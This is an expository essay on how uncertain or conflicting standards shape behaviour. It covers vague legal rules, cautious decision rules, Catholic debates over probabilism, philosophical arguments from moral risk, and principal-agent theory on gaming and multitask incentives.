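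As uncertainty grows, the agent's chance of satisfying the court appears to fall steadily, even when its level of care rises and then falls. Raskolnikov reran one of Craswell and Calfee's simulations, in which 500 is the best level of activity and lower numbers mean more care. As the standard deviation rises from 1 to 100, the agent's choice falls from 497 to 407, and its chance of satisfying the court falls from almost 100% to 82%. At a standard deviation of 400, the agent chooses 500 but has only a 50% chance of satisfying the court. The last column of the railway's table shows the same decline.

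The result comes from simulations, and it did not hold in 9 of the 40 symmetric cases that Raskolnikov checked. He discounts those nine because the standard in them was so vague that even perfect conduct had a substantial chance of failing, or outright evasion of succeeding. That is reasonable, but it limits the finding to moderately vague rules.

Raskolnikov uses it against the belief, common among regulators, that vague rules frighten people into behaving well. The railway example suggests that he and the regulators are partly talking about different things. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the railway becomes more careful, as the regulators expect, but also less likely to satisfy the court, as Raskolnikov says. The change would please a regulator who wants fewer fires, but not one who wants people to comply with the law.

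An agent's estimate of the standard can also change over time. Raskolnikov argues that clients press their lawyers to approve slightly less cautious positions each time, since less caution is cheaper. Without new guidance from the government, he argues, the profession gradually comes to read a vague rule as more lenient than it did at first. He presents this as a likely tendency and does not measure it.

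### When regulators pursue the worst cases

A firm may dislike uncertainty without taking more care in response. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov ask how uncertainty affects a risk-neutral firm's earnings. They concentrate on *targeted enforcement*, in which the authorities are more likely to act the further a firm falls short of the standard. Their running example is a livestock farm that must avoid being a "significant" polluter and decides how much of its waste to capture.

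Suppose the farm captures 50% of its waste. If the regulator is certain to require 50%, the farm is never short. If the regulator is equally likely to require 30% or 70%, the average requirement is still 50%, but half the time the farm is 20 points short and likely to face a penalty. The rest of the time, it captures 20 points more than required and gains nothing from the excess. The farm can adjust how much it captures, but Baker and Raskolnikov prove that it is still worse off than under the certain requirement. The same is true if every violation leads to a penalty that grows with the shortfall.

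Unlike uncertainty about the standard, uncertainty about the probability of an inspection or the size of the fine does not lead to overcompliance or undercompliance. A farm that cares only about its average payoff is indifferent between a fine of 100 and an equal chance of a fine of 50 or 150.

The effect of uncertainty reverses if the farm needs advance permission from a cautious regulator, who is more likely to approve a plan the further it exceeds the requirement. If the requirement is known to be 50%, the regulator never approves a plan to capture 50%. If the requirement is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the same plan exceeds it by 20 points half the time and has some chance of approval, so the farm prefers the vaguer rule.

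Baker and Raskolnikov argue that firms dislike vague law, citing a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. These answers fit Baker and Raskolnikov's model, but firms whose managers dislike risk or worry about bankruptcy would also give them, as the two partly acknowledge. The survey also relied on what firms said they would accept and did not observe them paying higher taxes for clearer guidance. It is weak evidence about overcompliance, because in the model a firm that loses from uncertainty may respond with either more care or less.

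### Agents who dislike risk

So far we have assumed that agents care only about average payoffs. Calfee and Craswell argue in an appendix that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to overcomply under full damages, because a risk-averse agent will pay more to reduce its chance of a large loss than the reduction saves it on average.

A factory that dislikes risk may take more care, or it may not seek approval at all. When approval is worth 100 and the inspector is chosen at random, care of 60 earns 8 more on average than care of 80, but care of 80 is certain to pass. A factory willing to give up more than 8 on average to avoid the gamble therefore chooses 80. If approval is worth only 60, however, care of 80 costs 4 more than approval is worth, so the factory can avoid risk only by not seeking approval, which is *abstention*.

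A factory's risk aversion may depend on its wealth. Suppose its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a standard way of representing risk aversion. A factory that starts with 40 would have only 4 left if it chose care of 60 and drew the strict inspector. It chooses care of 80 when approval is worth 100 and abstains when approval is worth 60. A factory that starts with 200 chooses care of 60 in both cases.

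Half-measures are unattractive to a very cautious agent. If the factory raises its care from 40 to 60, its chance of passing rises from 30% to 80%, but the most it can lose also rises from 16 to 36. An agent that considers only the worst outcome would rather take no care than quite a lot.

#### Maximin

Under the *maximin* rule, an agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. With approval worth 100, the factory chooses 80, the only level whose worst outcome is a gain. With approval worth 60, the worst outcomes at levels 0, 40, 60 and 80 are 0, −16, −36 and −4, so the factory abstains. At this lower value, a factory that maximised its average payoff would choose level 60 and expect to gain 12.

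A maximin factory facing a randomly drawn inspector behaves as if it had to satisfy all three inspectors. It meets the strictest standard if that is profitable and otherwise does nothing.

The rule needs no probabilities, so an agent who has none can still use it. But it gives an inspector with a one-in-a-million chance of coming as much weight as one who comes every year. If the factory cannot rule out an inspector who demands care of 100, no level of care has a better worst outcome than abstaining. An agent who uses this rule must first decide which evaluators are plausible, and that decision largely determines its choice.

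#### Ambiguity aversion

People often know the probabilities only roughly. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown probabilities, as distinct from a dislike of risk. For example, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this attitude in 1989. Their agent has a set of probability distributions that it considers possible. For each option, it calculates the expected payoff under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest. It then chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

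Suppose the factory believes that the strict inspector's probability is between 0.05 and 0.45, with the lenient and middling inspectors keeping their relative chances. The least favourable value for care of 60 is 0.45. If approval is worth 100, the expected payoff from care of 60 is then 55 − 36 = 19, which is less than the 36 from care of 80, so the factory chooses 80. If approval is worth 60, the expected payoff from care of 60 is 33 − 36 = −3, and the factory abstains. If it had used the midpoint of the range, 0.25, it would have chosen 60 in both cases.

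Maximin is the special case in which the agent rules out no distribution. If the set contains only one distribution, the agent maximises its expected payoff. A factory that could narrow the range to between 0.05 and 0.25 would choose 60 again. Better information about who the inspectors are can therefore make an agent less careful, even if the highest conceivable standard stays the same.

#### Minimax regret

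An agent may instead worry about how much better it could have done. Its *regret* is the best payoff available in a given case minus the payoff it got. An agent following the *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

With approval worth 100, a factory at 80 has a largest regret of 48, when the lenient inspector comes and it gets 36 instead of the 84 it would have got at 40. At 60, its largest regret is 72, when the strict inspector comes and it gets −36 instead of the 36 it would have got at 80, so the rule chooses 80.

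With approval worth 60, the largest regrets at 0, 40, 60 and 80 are 44, 40, 36 and 48, so the factory chooses 60, which has the smallest of these. Unlike the maximin factory, it counts the profit it would lose by staying closed. Meeting the strictest standard also carries regret, because the extra effort is wasted if a lenient inspector comes.

Oddly, under this rule the factory stays open only because the lenient inspector might come, however unlikely that is. If that inspector could not come at all, the largest regret from abstaining would drop from 44 to 24 and the factory would close.

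| Decision rule | Approval worth 100 | Approval worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | 60 | 60 |
| Maximin | 80 | Abstain |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, strict inspector between 0.05 and 0.45 | 80 | Abstain |
| Minimax regret | 80 | 60 |

All three cautious rules select the strictest standard when the prize is large, but they make different choices when the prize is too small to cover the cost of meeting that standard.

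### Defensive medicine and chilled speech

Doctors and speakers are the usual examples of people who become too cautious when their liability is uncertain. *Defensive medicine* refers to medical decisions made mainly to avoid being sued. It includes ordering extra tests and referrals, and also abstaining by refusing risky patients or procedures.

Calfee and Craswell's railway pays for its own spark arresters, which limits how much it will spend on them. Doctors often do not pay for the scans they order. In an invented example, a scan costs an insurer 500, is worth 200 to the patient's health, and reduces the doctor's expected losses from lawsuits by 20. The doctor gains by ordering it, although it costs 300 more than it is worth to the patient. Doctors may therefore overcomply even when the legal standard is so vague that a railway would not.

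Fear of lawsuits is supposed to prompt some tests, so a doctor who admits ordering a test out of that fear has not necessarily overcomplied. If the scan were worth 600 to the patient, the doctor would have the same selfish reason to order it, and the patient would be better off. Determining whether a test was overcompliance requires evidence about patients' health as well as spending.

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful conduct, usually speech, because they fear a court will treat it as unlawful. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that uncertain meanings lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundaries were clear. Raskolnikov lists the case among official statements of the view that vagueness makes people cautious.

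The railway's choices support the Court's claim only for moderately vague rules with a penalty that jumps at the threshold. The claim is more plausible for speech, because much of the benefit of an article or a protest goes to other people, while the speaker may have little to gain personally and a fine or a prison term to lose. Speakers can also easily remove most of the risk by keeping quiet. Their choice is close to that of the factory whose approval is worth 60, and even someone only slightly averse to risk would readily abstain. But the Court was making a general remark about how people behave, and the case does not measure how many stayed silent.

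## Whether one must follow the stricter of two moral opinions

The factory and the railway take extra care only when it pays them to. Catholic theologians argued for more than two centuries about whether people have a duty to be cautious when respected authorities disagree about whether an act is a sin. Suppose some theologians consider a loan contract usury, which God forbids, while others consider it lawful. A merchant who wants to sign it needs to know whether he may rely on the second group.

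Theologians called the opinion that the law forbids an act the *safe* opinion, because anyone who follows it avoids sin whichever opinion is right. They called the opinion that the law allows the act *less safe*. The merchant has only one final evaluator, God, and the theologians can only estimate what God requires. They are more like lawyers advising a client about a vague statute than like the factory's inspectors, who each decide for themselves what passes.

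Schuessler (2026) explains in *Probabilitas* that an opinion used to be called *probable* if competent people held it or good arguments supported it, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. Theologians ranked opinions as more, less or equally probable without using numbers. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* (1911), the usual view among the more lenient theologians was that five or six learned and prudent authors could make an opinion *solidly probable* if they reached it independently and did not merely collect other people's opinions.

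The main positions differ in how much support the less safe opinion needs before a person may act on it.

| Position | When a person may act on the less safe opinion |
|---|---|
| Tutiorism, or rigorism | Only if it is certain or, in a milder form, most probable |
| Probabiliorism | If it is more probable than the safe opinion |
| Equiprobabilism | If it is about as probable as the safe opinion, and the doubt is whether a law has come into force |
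| Probabilism | If it is solidly probable, even when the safe opinion is more probable |
| Laxism | If it is even slightly probable |

Strict tutiorism in effect permits an act only if every credible authority approves it, while laxism comes close to permitting any act that one of them approves.

Even probabilists required more than a probable opinion in some matters. A priest could not normally rely on a probable opinion about whether a sacrament was valid. A man who was unsure whether he had paid a debt could not assume that he had, and the prevailing view was that he owed at least part of it, in proportion to the doubt.

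### The case for each position

Tutiorists argued that a person who sincerely wants to obey God should follow the safe opinion, because only that opinion removes the risk of *material sin*. Material sin means doing something forbidden without knowing that it is forbidden.

The theologian F. J. Connell objects that a rule requiring people to follow the stricter opinion would have placed an "intolerable burden" on them and left conscientious people constantly anxious. His objection concerns the combined burden of obeying every strict opinion, which can be heavy even if each one is easy to obey.

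Probabiliorists argued that a reasonable person accepts the better-supported answer when deciding what is true, and should do the same when deciding how to act. Probabilists replied that ordinary people cannot rank the arguments on difficult moral questions, and that experts often disagree about the ranking. They added that if the aim is to avoid material sin, the probabiliorists' argument leads to tutiorism, because a person who acts on an opinion only slightly more probable than its opposite still runs a considerable risk of committing it.

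Equiprobabilists borrowed a principle from property disputes, that in doubt the party in possession has the better claim. They held that liberty is in possession when nobody knows whether a law has come into force, and that the law is in possession when nobody knows whether it has ended. Under the Catholic ban on eating meat on Fridays, for example, a man who cannot tell late on Thursday night whether midnight has passed may eat meat, but he may not if he has the same doubt late on Friday night. Probabilists answered that liberty is always in possession, because a law can only bind people who were free before it.

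The probabilists' main argument was that a law binds only if the legislator has made it known. They reasoned that if learned and prudent people still have solid reasons to think an act is lawful, God has not made the prohibition known well enough, and "a doubtful law does not bind". Equiprobabilists replied that the law is then only *probably* not known well enough, and that whether such a law binds is the question in dispute. Their reply seems right. The principle is plausible when the arguments are evenly balanced, but it needs further support when most of the evidence points to a prohibition.

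A laxist could extend the probabilists' reasoning and argue that if a law binds only when it is certain, any real doubt, however small, should release people from it. Probabilists avoided this by requiring reasons that could persuade many prudent people, but their critics thought it too easy to find five or six serious authors in favour of almost anything. *Christian Moral Principles* compares laxism to letting a child go from one authority to another until somebody absentmindedly says yes. Probabilists did at least forbid people to combine opposite opinions for convenience. For example, late on a Friday, a priest could not both eat meat on the grounds that the day was probably over and put off his last prayers on the grounds that it probably was not.

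### From Medina to the papal condemnations

Before probabilism, a person faced with competing opinions could normally follow either the more probable one or the safer one. They had to follow the safer one only when there was a danger of particularly serious harm. In a commentary on Thomas Aquinas published in 1577, Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at the University of Salamanca, wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. As Schuessler describes, most Catholic theologians soon accepted probabilism, and the Jesuits did much to develop it. Almost all Protestant theologians rejected it.

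Opposition within the Church grew from the 1640s. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement named after Bishop Cornelius Jansen of Ypres, adopted tutiorism. The mathematician Blaise Pascal took their side in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). In several of the letters, the narrator questions a good-natured Jesuit, who shows him how a confessor can find an author to excuse almost any sin. Pope Alexander VII condemned the *Letters* in 1657.

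Alexander VII also condemned some of the leniency that Pascal had attacked. Catholic Fidelity's *sources of catholic dogma 1100-1200*, an unofficial English copy of a standard collection of church documents, lists 28 propositions that he condemned on 24 September 1665 and 17 more on 18 March 1666. Most excuse particular acts, but some concern the use of authorities. According to one, a recent author's opinion counts as probable unless someone can show that the Holy See has rejected it. According to another, a judge may take money for favouring one side when equally probable opinions support both.

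Innocent XI condemned another 65 propositions in March 1679. The third held that people always act prudently when they rely on a probability, "however slight", which is laxism stated as a general rule. The closing verdict, as printed in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, condemns all 65 "at least as scandalous and in practice pernicious". Catholic Fidelity dates the condemnation to 4 March, but Henricus de Sancto Ignatio's *Ethica Amoris, Sive Theologia Sanctorum* (1709) gives 2 March.

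Henricus, a moderate tutiorist, also claimed that the decree had overturned the main foundations of probabilism. This claim is too strong, because the third proposition concerns slight probability, while probabilists required solid probability.

Innocent XI disliked probabilism. In 1680, after the Jesuit Thyrsus González sent him a letter defending the more probable opinion, he ordered the head of the Jesuits to let members of the order write against probabilism. Copies of this decree differ on whether the pope told González to attack the doctrine. In the Catholic Encyclopedia's text, which follows a version that the Holy Office published in 1902, he tells González to "manfully attack" it. In Catholic Fidelity's copy, he tells him *not* to attack it vigorously. The first reading fits the rest of the decree better, since both copies go on to let Jesuits in general oppose probabilism.

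In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned strict tutiorism when he rejected a proposition from the Irish Jansenist John Sinnich, who had taught that nobody may follow a less safe opinion, even if it is the most probable of all. The popes had now ruled out both extremes but had not chosen among the positions in between.

The most influential later figure was Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian whom the Church made a saint in 1839. He began as a probabiliorist, defended probabilism in treatises of 1749 and 1755, and adopted equiprobabilism around 1762. Both probabilists and equiprobabilists could therefore cite the Church's approval of his works. Some probabilists argued that he had changed only his wording. The Catholic Encyclopedia finds little practical difference between moderate versions of the two positions when the doubt is about whether a law exists.

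Jewish law has a more limited rule of caution. A person in doubt follows the strict view on laws of the Torah, which are more serious, and the lenient view on rules that the rabbis added. The Talmud applies this rule to disagreements between sages only when neither is the greater authority. As in the Catholic cases of sacraments and debts, how cautious a person must be depends on what a mistake would affect.

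### The modern argument from moral risk

Several recent philosophers have defended something close to tutiorism without relying on religious authorities. They ask what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. Ted Lockhart discussed the problem at length in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). In 2007, Alexander Guerrero argued that someone who does not know whether a living thing has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless something of substantial moral importance compels them to.

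*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) gives the example of Martha, who is deciding between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is fairly sure, but not certain, that eating meat is permissible. She has no doubt that eating tofu is permissible.

| | If eating meat is seriously wrong | If eating meat is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Tofu | Not wrong | Not wrong |

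If Martha cares only about avoiding wrongdoing, tofu dominates steak, since it is never worse and may be better. She doesn't need to know the exact probability that eating meat is wrong, only that it is above zero. She doesn't need to compare the two moral theories either, because each ranks the dishes separately. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* likewise uses a restaurant choice to argue that people can sometimes decide even when they cannot compare the values that different theories assign.

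Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, makes a general case for taking moral risks seriously. In one of his examples, a medical school dean must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. The dean chooses A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Most people would think badly of him, even if the other six members turned out to be right.

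Matheson's *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* adds that disagreement among thoughtful people makes such cases more common than they seem. Someone sure that an act is permissible may have reason to become less sure after learning how many informed people disagree. Matheson applies a principle of caution to eating meat, abortion and charitable giving.

### When refraining is not free

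The steak table records only whether an act is wrong. But if meat is permissible and Martha enjoys it more than tofu, steak is the better choice in the right-hand column. Tofu then no longer dominates, and she has to weigh a small but certain loss of enjoyment against the risk of doing wrong. Moller's example avoids this problem because the dean loses almost nothing by choosing plan B.

Following the stricter opinion would be a much greater burden in Weatherson's example of Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant and thinks that abortion is probably permissible. Continuing the pregnancy may change the rest of her life. The moral risk may still matter, but dominance cannot settle her decision as it might settle the dean's.

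Small sacrifices can also add up. Suppose a person learns of fifty practices that some credible moral theory forbids, and that giving up each one takes away a hundredth of what makes their life go well. Each sacrifice may seem minor, but together they would take away half. This is another form of Connell's complaint about tutiorism. It applies especially to charitable giving, because a person could almost always give more.

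The dominance argument also fails if some credible theory requires the act. A doctor may be unsure whether to give a dying patient in severe pain a lethal dose. Giving it may count as murder under one theory and refusing it as cruelty under another, so no option is permissible under every theory. Laws often raise the same difficulty. Weatherson, following Moller, notes that a legislator who bans abortion also takes a serious moral risk, because the ban may interfere with people's liberty without good reason. An argument that Agnes should avoid a possible wrong does not by itself justify forcing her to avoid it.

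### Whether wrongness is what people should avoid

Weatherson objects even when a person loses nothing by refraining. He thinks people never need to take moral risk into account. He accepts that ordinary risks matter, so Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser, should not add syrup from an unmarked bottle that might contain arsenic. But he thinks her case differs from Martha's, because Carla doesn't know what her act will do to other people. Martha knows what eating steak involves and is unsure only about its moral significance.

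Weatherson supports the distinction with a case about self-interest. Bob has learned all he can from visual art, and it gives him no pleasure. A colleague believes that appreciating beauty is good for people in itself, even when they don't enjoy it. Bob thinks this is probably false, and in the example it is. He could visit a gallery on his way home with almost no inconvenience, but he doesn't. Weatherson considers this perfectly rational, although the visit might have improved Bob's life if his colleague had been right. It would be irrational for Bob to risk his health or happiness for nothing, but it doesn't follow that he should protect everything that some theory counts as part of his welfare.

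The example is persuasive partly because Bob is nearly sure of his view and happens to be right. If he thought his colleague had an even chance of being right, walking past a free gallery would seem harder to defend.

Weatherson's deeper objection concerns motives. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael Smith between caring about things that are in fact right, such as honesty or other people's well-being, and caring about doing what is right, whatever that may be. Smith calls the second motive a fetish. A good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake. Martha, by contrast, would give up steak only to avoid doing wrong, because in the example she doesn't value the cow's interests enough to give it up for the cow's sake.

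A defender of caution can reply that Martha's doubt is about the cow and not only her own moral record, since she may worry that an animal's suffering matters more than she has assumed. People also read and argue about difficult moral questions before they act, and others don't usually consider that a vice. Smith's point shows that virtue involves more than a concern with avoiding wrongdoing oneself, but not that a good person would ignore serious doubts.

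Weatherson also raises a logical problem for one version of the argument, whose principle is that an act is wrong if it might be wrong and some alternative is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this principle, thinks that eating meat is very probably permissible, knows that eating tofu is permissible, and knows that she has these beliefs. The principle then implies that eating meat is wrong for her, so she should be certain that it is wrong, which contradicts her belief that it is very probably permissible. Anyone who is certain of the principle therefore cannot coherently remain unsure about meat.

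Lockhart's version avoids the contradiction by calling the risky choice irrational rather than wrong. The Catholic theologians had also separated the question of whether an act was forbidden from the question of whether someone in doubt could do it. A merchant could be unsure whether the law forbade a contract and still be certain that he was allowed to sign it, because a separate principle covered how to act in doubt. But theologians disagreed about that principle too. Critics of probabilism argued that such a principle had to be certain to be of any use, and that probabilism could not be certain while so many theologians rejected it.

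Weatherson doubts that Lockhart's change helps, because it seems strange to call Martha irrational but not immoral. He also argues that sincere moral belief does not excuse people the way sincere factual belief does. A woman who takes her husband to a restaurant that unexpectedly serves bad food need not feel guilty when he falls ill. A father in the 1950s who saved for his son's education but not his daughter's should feel guilty when he sees his mistake, even if he sincerely believed he was right. Weatherson uses this contrast to reject the idea that what people ought to do depends on their own moral beliefs. But the contrast also gives someone who is unsure what is right some reason for caution, because relying on a moral belief that may well be false is more dangerous if being wrong is no excuse.

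### Weighing the theories

Once refraining has a cost, dominance says nothing, and an agent needs some way to weigh the risk. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strong a reason that theory gives for choosing it, compared with the alternatives. The agent multiplies each theory's figure for an option by the probability that the theory is true, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

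EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + …

This approach treats a moral theory much as the factory treats an inspector who may come. Suppose Martha gives a probability of 0.1 to a theory on which eating steak scores −100, and 0.9 to a theory on which it scores 5 because she enjoys it. Tofu scores 0 under both. The expected score for steak is −10 + 4.5 = −5.5, so she should choose tofu. If the probability of the strict theory fell below about 4.8%, she should choose steak. The strict theory can therefore determine her choice even when it is less probable, but it doesn't always.

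The idea has Catholic precedents. Schuessler reports that scholastic writers on insurance came close to the modern notion of expected value in the first half of the seventeenth century. In 1646, for example, Pedro de Oñate required the premium to double if the risk doubled. Much later, a minor position called *compensationism* held that a person needed a good reason to act against a doubtful law, and a stronger one if the law was more serious or more likely to exist. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, probabilists replied that preserving liberty was already reason enough.

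#### Comparing theories

The calculation puts both theories' scores on one scale, but neither theory supplies that scale. A theory on which eating meat is seriously wrong doesn't specify how that wrong compares with the value another theory gives to a pleasant meal. Changing the −100 to −10 would lead Martha to choose steak, and it is hard to know what evidence could decide between the two numbers. Some theories don't use amounts and only rank options or divide them into permitted and forbidden.

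MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose other methods for such cases. If the theories only rank the options, the agent can treat each ranking as a vote, weighted by the probability of the theory. If each theory also measures how much better one option is than another, but in units that can't be compared across theories, the agent can rescale the theories so that choiceworthiness varies equally across options under each one.

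The result depends heavily on which options are included in the rescaling. If Martha considered only steak and tofu, rescaling would make the difference between them equally large under both theories. She would then follow the more probable theory, as a probabiliorist would, and choose steak. Rescaling over a wider range of options can preserve the difference in stakes, so that eating meat remains a grave matter under one theory and a minor one under the other.

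#### When the highest stakes decide

Even if theories are comparable, the most extreme one may determine every decision. Suppose Martha gives a probability of one in a thousand to a theory on which eating steak scores −1,000,000. That theory alone contributes −1,000 to the weighted average, so her other views about meat hardly matter. If a wrong is infinitely bad according to a theory, any probability above zero is enough for that theory to decide the matter. An agent that follows such a theory behaves much like one that uses maximin, although it has calculated an average.

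MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes cause trouble for expected-value reasoning even when all the uncertainty is about facts. This is a fair answer to the charge that moral uncertainty creates a special problem, but it doesn't help Martha decide what to do. She could ignore theories below some probability, or limit how much any one theory can count, though either limit would be partly arbitrary.

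### Rival gods

Pascal, who had attacked the probabilists for their leniency, also gave the best-known argument for acting on whichever possibility has the highest stakes. In his wager, a believer loses little if God does not exist and gains an infinite reward if God does, so anyone who gives God's existence any chance at all should try to believe. Weatherson compares arguments from moral risk to this wager, since under both, people should act as if a view were true merely because it might be.

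The *many-gods objection* is that Pascal considered only one possible god. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason the same way. Suppose one god gives an infinite reward only to Christians and another gives an infinite reward only to Muslims. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so both choices have the same expected value, and the wager no longer gives a reason to choose Christianity over Islam.

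The objection applies to moral theories if they make opposite demands. The doctor with the dying patient may fear being guilty of murder on one theory and of cruelty on another. If each theory treats the wrong it condemns as infinitely bad, both options have infinitely bad expected value, and the doctor cannot choose by comparing them. The comparison is possible when the stakes are finite. Suppose the doctor gives a probability of 0.1 to the theory that condemns giving the dose, at −100, and 0.2 to the theory that condemns refusing it, at −60. Giving the dose then has an expected value of −10 and refusing it −12, so the doctor should give the dose, even though the theory that condemns it attaches the larger penalty.

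A defender of the wager can reply that some imaginable gods are more likely than others, and that when several offer infinite rewards, one should bet on the most probable. But a person who accepts this has to judge which religion is more likely to be true, and Pascal had hoped to show that the stakes made that judgment unnecessary.

The objection is weaker against the argument about meat. Few people would consider a theory that makes eating steak a sacred duty nearly as probable as the view that killing animals for food is wrong.

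## Standards that cannot all be met

The doctor with the dying patient may have no option that every moral theory permits, and institutions can put an agent in the same position. If an air-quality inspector wants a workshop's vents at least 60% open and a noise inspector wants them at most 40% open, no setting satisfies both.

When conflicting standards overlap, the agent can aim for the overlap, as the writer with two editors can. The workshop's two standards do not overlap and neither inspector is stricter, so the workshop cannot use the advice to meet the strictest standard. If it needs approval from both inspectors, it should not apply. If it needs approval from only one and either will do, it should choose the cheaper setting. If one inspector is chosen at random and both settings cost the same, it should satisfy the inspector more likely to be chosen. A workshop that used the maximin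 rule would not apply if applying cost anything, because at least one inspector would reject any setting it chose.

Setting the vents at 50% would fail both inspections. A compromise can help only if evaluators give partial credit, and even then it depends on how they deduct points. Suppose the noise inspector wants the vents shut and the air inspector wants them fully open. Each awards up to 100 points, and the workshop wants the highest total. If each inspector deducts the square of the distance from their ideal, divided by 100, the workshop gets 75 points from each at 50%, for a total of 150, compared with 100 at either extreme. If each instead deducts ten times the square root of the distance, even a small departure from the ideal loses many points. The total is then only about 59 at 50% and still 100 at either extreme, so the workshop should satisfy one inspector fully and ignore the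 other.

Evaluators sometimes try to settle such a conflict by agreeing on a single measure. Manheim warns that if they specify the measure clearly but their goals remain incompatible, the reward will probably be either impossible to earn or easy to earn in ways unrelated to the goals. He recommends negotiating goals that everyone finds acceptable, even if nobody finds them ideal, and thinks an incoherent metric is often worse than none.

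### Complying on paper

The workshop could also adopt a written ventilation policy for one inspector and a written noise policy for the other, and then set the vents however the day's work requires. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this *decoupling* in a 1977 article. They argued that organisations adopt policies, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and that these expectations often conflict with one another or with efficient work. An organisation can cope by keeping these formal arrangements for outsiders to see without basing its daily work on them. It also avoids close inspection of that work, and people inside and outside it assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

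Decoupling is a form of gaming if the evaluator treats the written policy as a proxy for conduct. But the workshop has no honest way to satisfy both inspectors. If the inspectors began to measure the vents, the workshop would have to choose openly which one to satisfy, and the other would still be dissatisfied. Some evaluators may prefer not to check whether conduct matches the policy. Manheim mentions companies that officially promote people based on metrics but let managers apply those metrics selectively, so that managers can use the numbers to justify decisions made for other reasons.

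### When effort follows the rewards

Most conflicts are less absolute than the workshop's. A teacher can prepare pupils for a standardised test and also encourage their curiosity, but both take time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a *principal* (the party who wants the work done and sets the pay) needs several things from one worker but can measure only some of them.

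Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and pupils' speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be best, even when good measures of some of the work exist. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

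Their proof uses a contractor who is renovating a house. Suppose he is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't care how he divides the hours between speed and careful workmanship. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done with no care is worthless to her. On a fixed wage, he will divide his time as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends all his time on speed. Her best contract therefore has no bonus, even if he doesn't mind risk.

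Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often reward it, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would cancel any deadline.

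The contractor abandons care completely because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for him. In less extreme cases, some bonus is worthwhile. Let θ measure how much work on one task adds to the strain of work on the other, from 0 for no effect to 1 for perfect substitutes. Let R be the worker's risk aversion multiplied by the noise in the measured task. If the tasks are equally valuable and equally tiring, and the worker does some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, the formula in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* for the best bonus on the measured task reduces to

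b = (1 − θ) / (1 + R(1 − θ²)),

where b is a fraction of what the measured task is worth to the principal. With R = 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when θ is 0, about 0.29 when θ is 0.5, and zero when θ is 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, θ is negative and the bonus should be larger. At θ = −0.5 it is about 0.86.

A principal can therefore encourage a task that it cannot measure by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. This is harder when the tasks matter to different evaluators. If a school authority pays teachers for test scores and parents want curiosity, the parents may have no measurable result to reward, and they can get more of the teachers' time only if the authority pays less for scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

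They cite studies of American electronics firms as support. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. That fits the theory, in which employees have weaker incentives than independent agents and so neglect unmeasured work less. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how firms organise sales and doesn't show salespeople moving effort from one task to another.

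### Several principals and one agent

The homeowner sets all of the contractor's rewards, so she can at least weigh one task against another. In *common agency*, several principals each set rewards for the same agent. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) give the example of a brand manager who reports to both a marketing and a financial vice-president. Another example is a taxpayer who faces income taxes from both the state and federal governments, which may want different balances between equity and efficiency.

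In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman prove that the principals' offers can lead their common agent to an efficient action when information is complete, which includes everyone being able to see what the agent does. Their result concerns *truthful* offers, in which the amount each principal offers for an action rises and falls roughly with the action's value to that principal. If the workshop's employees would pay 50 for open vents and its neighbours would pay 30 for closed ones, the workshop opens the vents.

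The outcome is worse when effort is hidden and results depend partly on luck. The economist Avinash Dixit showed that several uncoordinated principals then weaken the agent's incentives, and he applied the idea to government in work including *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997). *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, derives the result for two principals and states it for any number.

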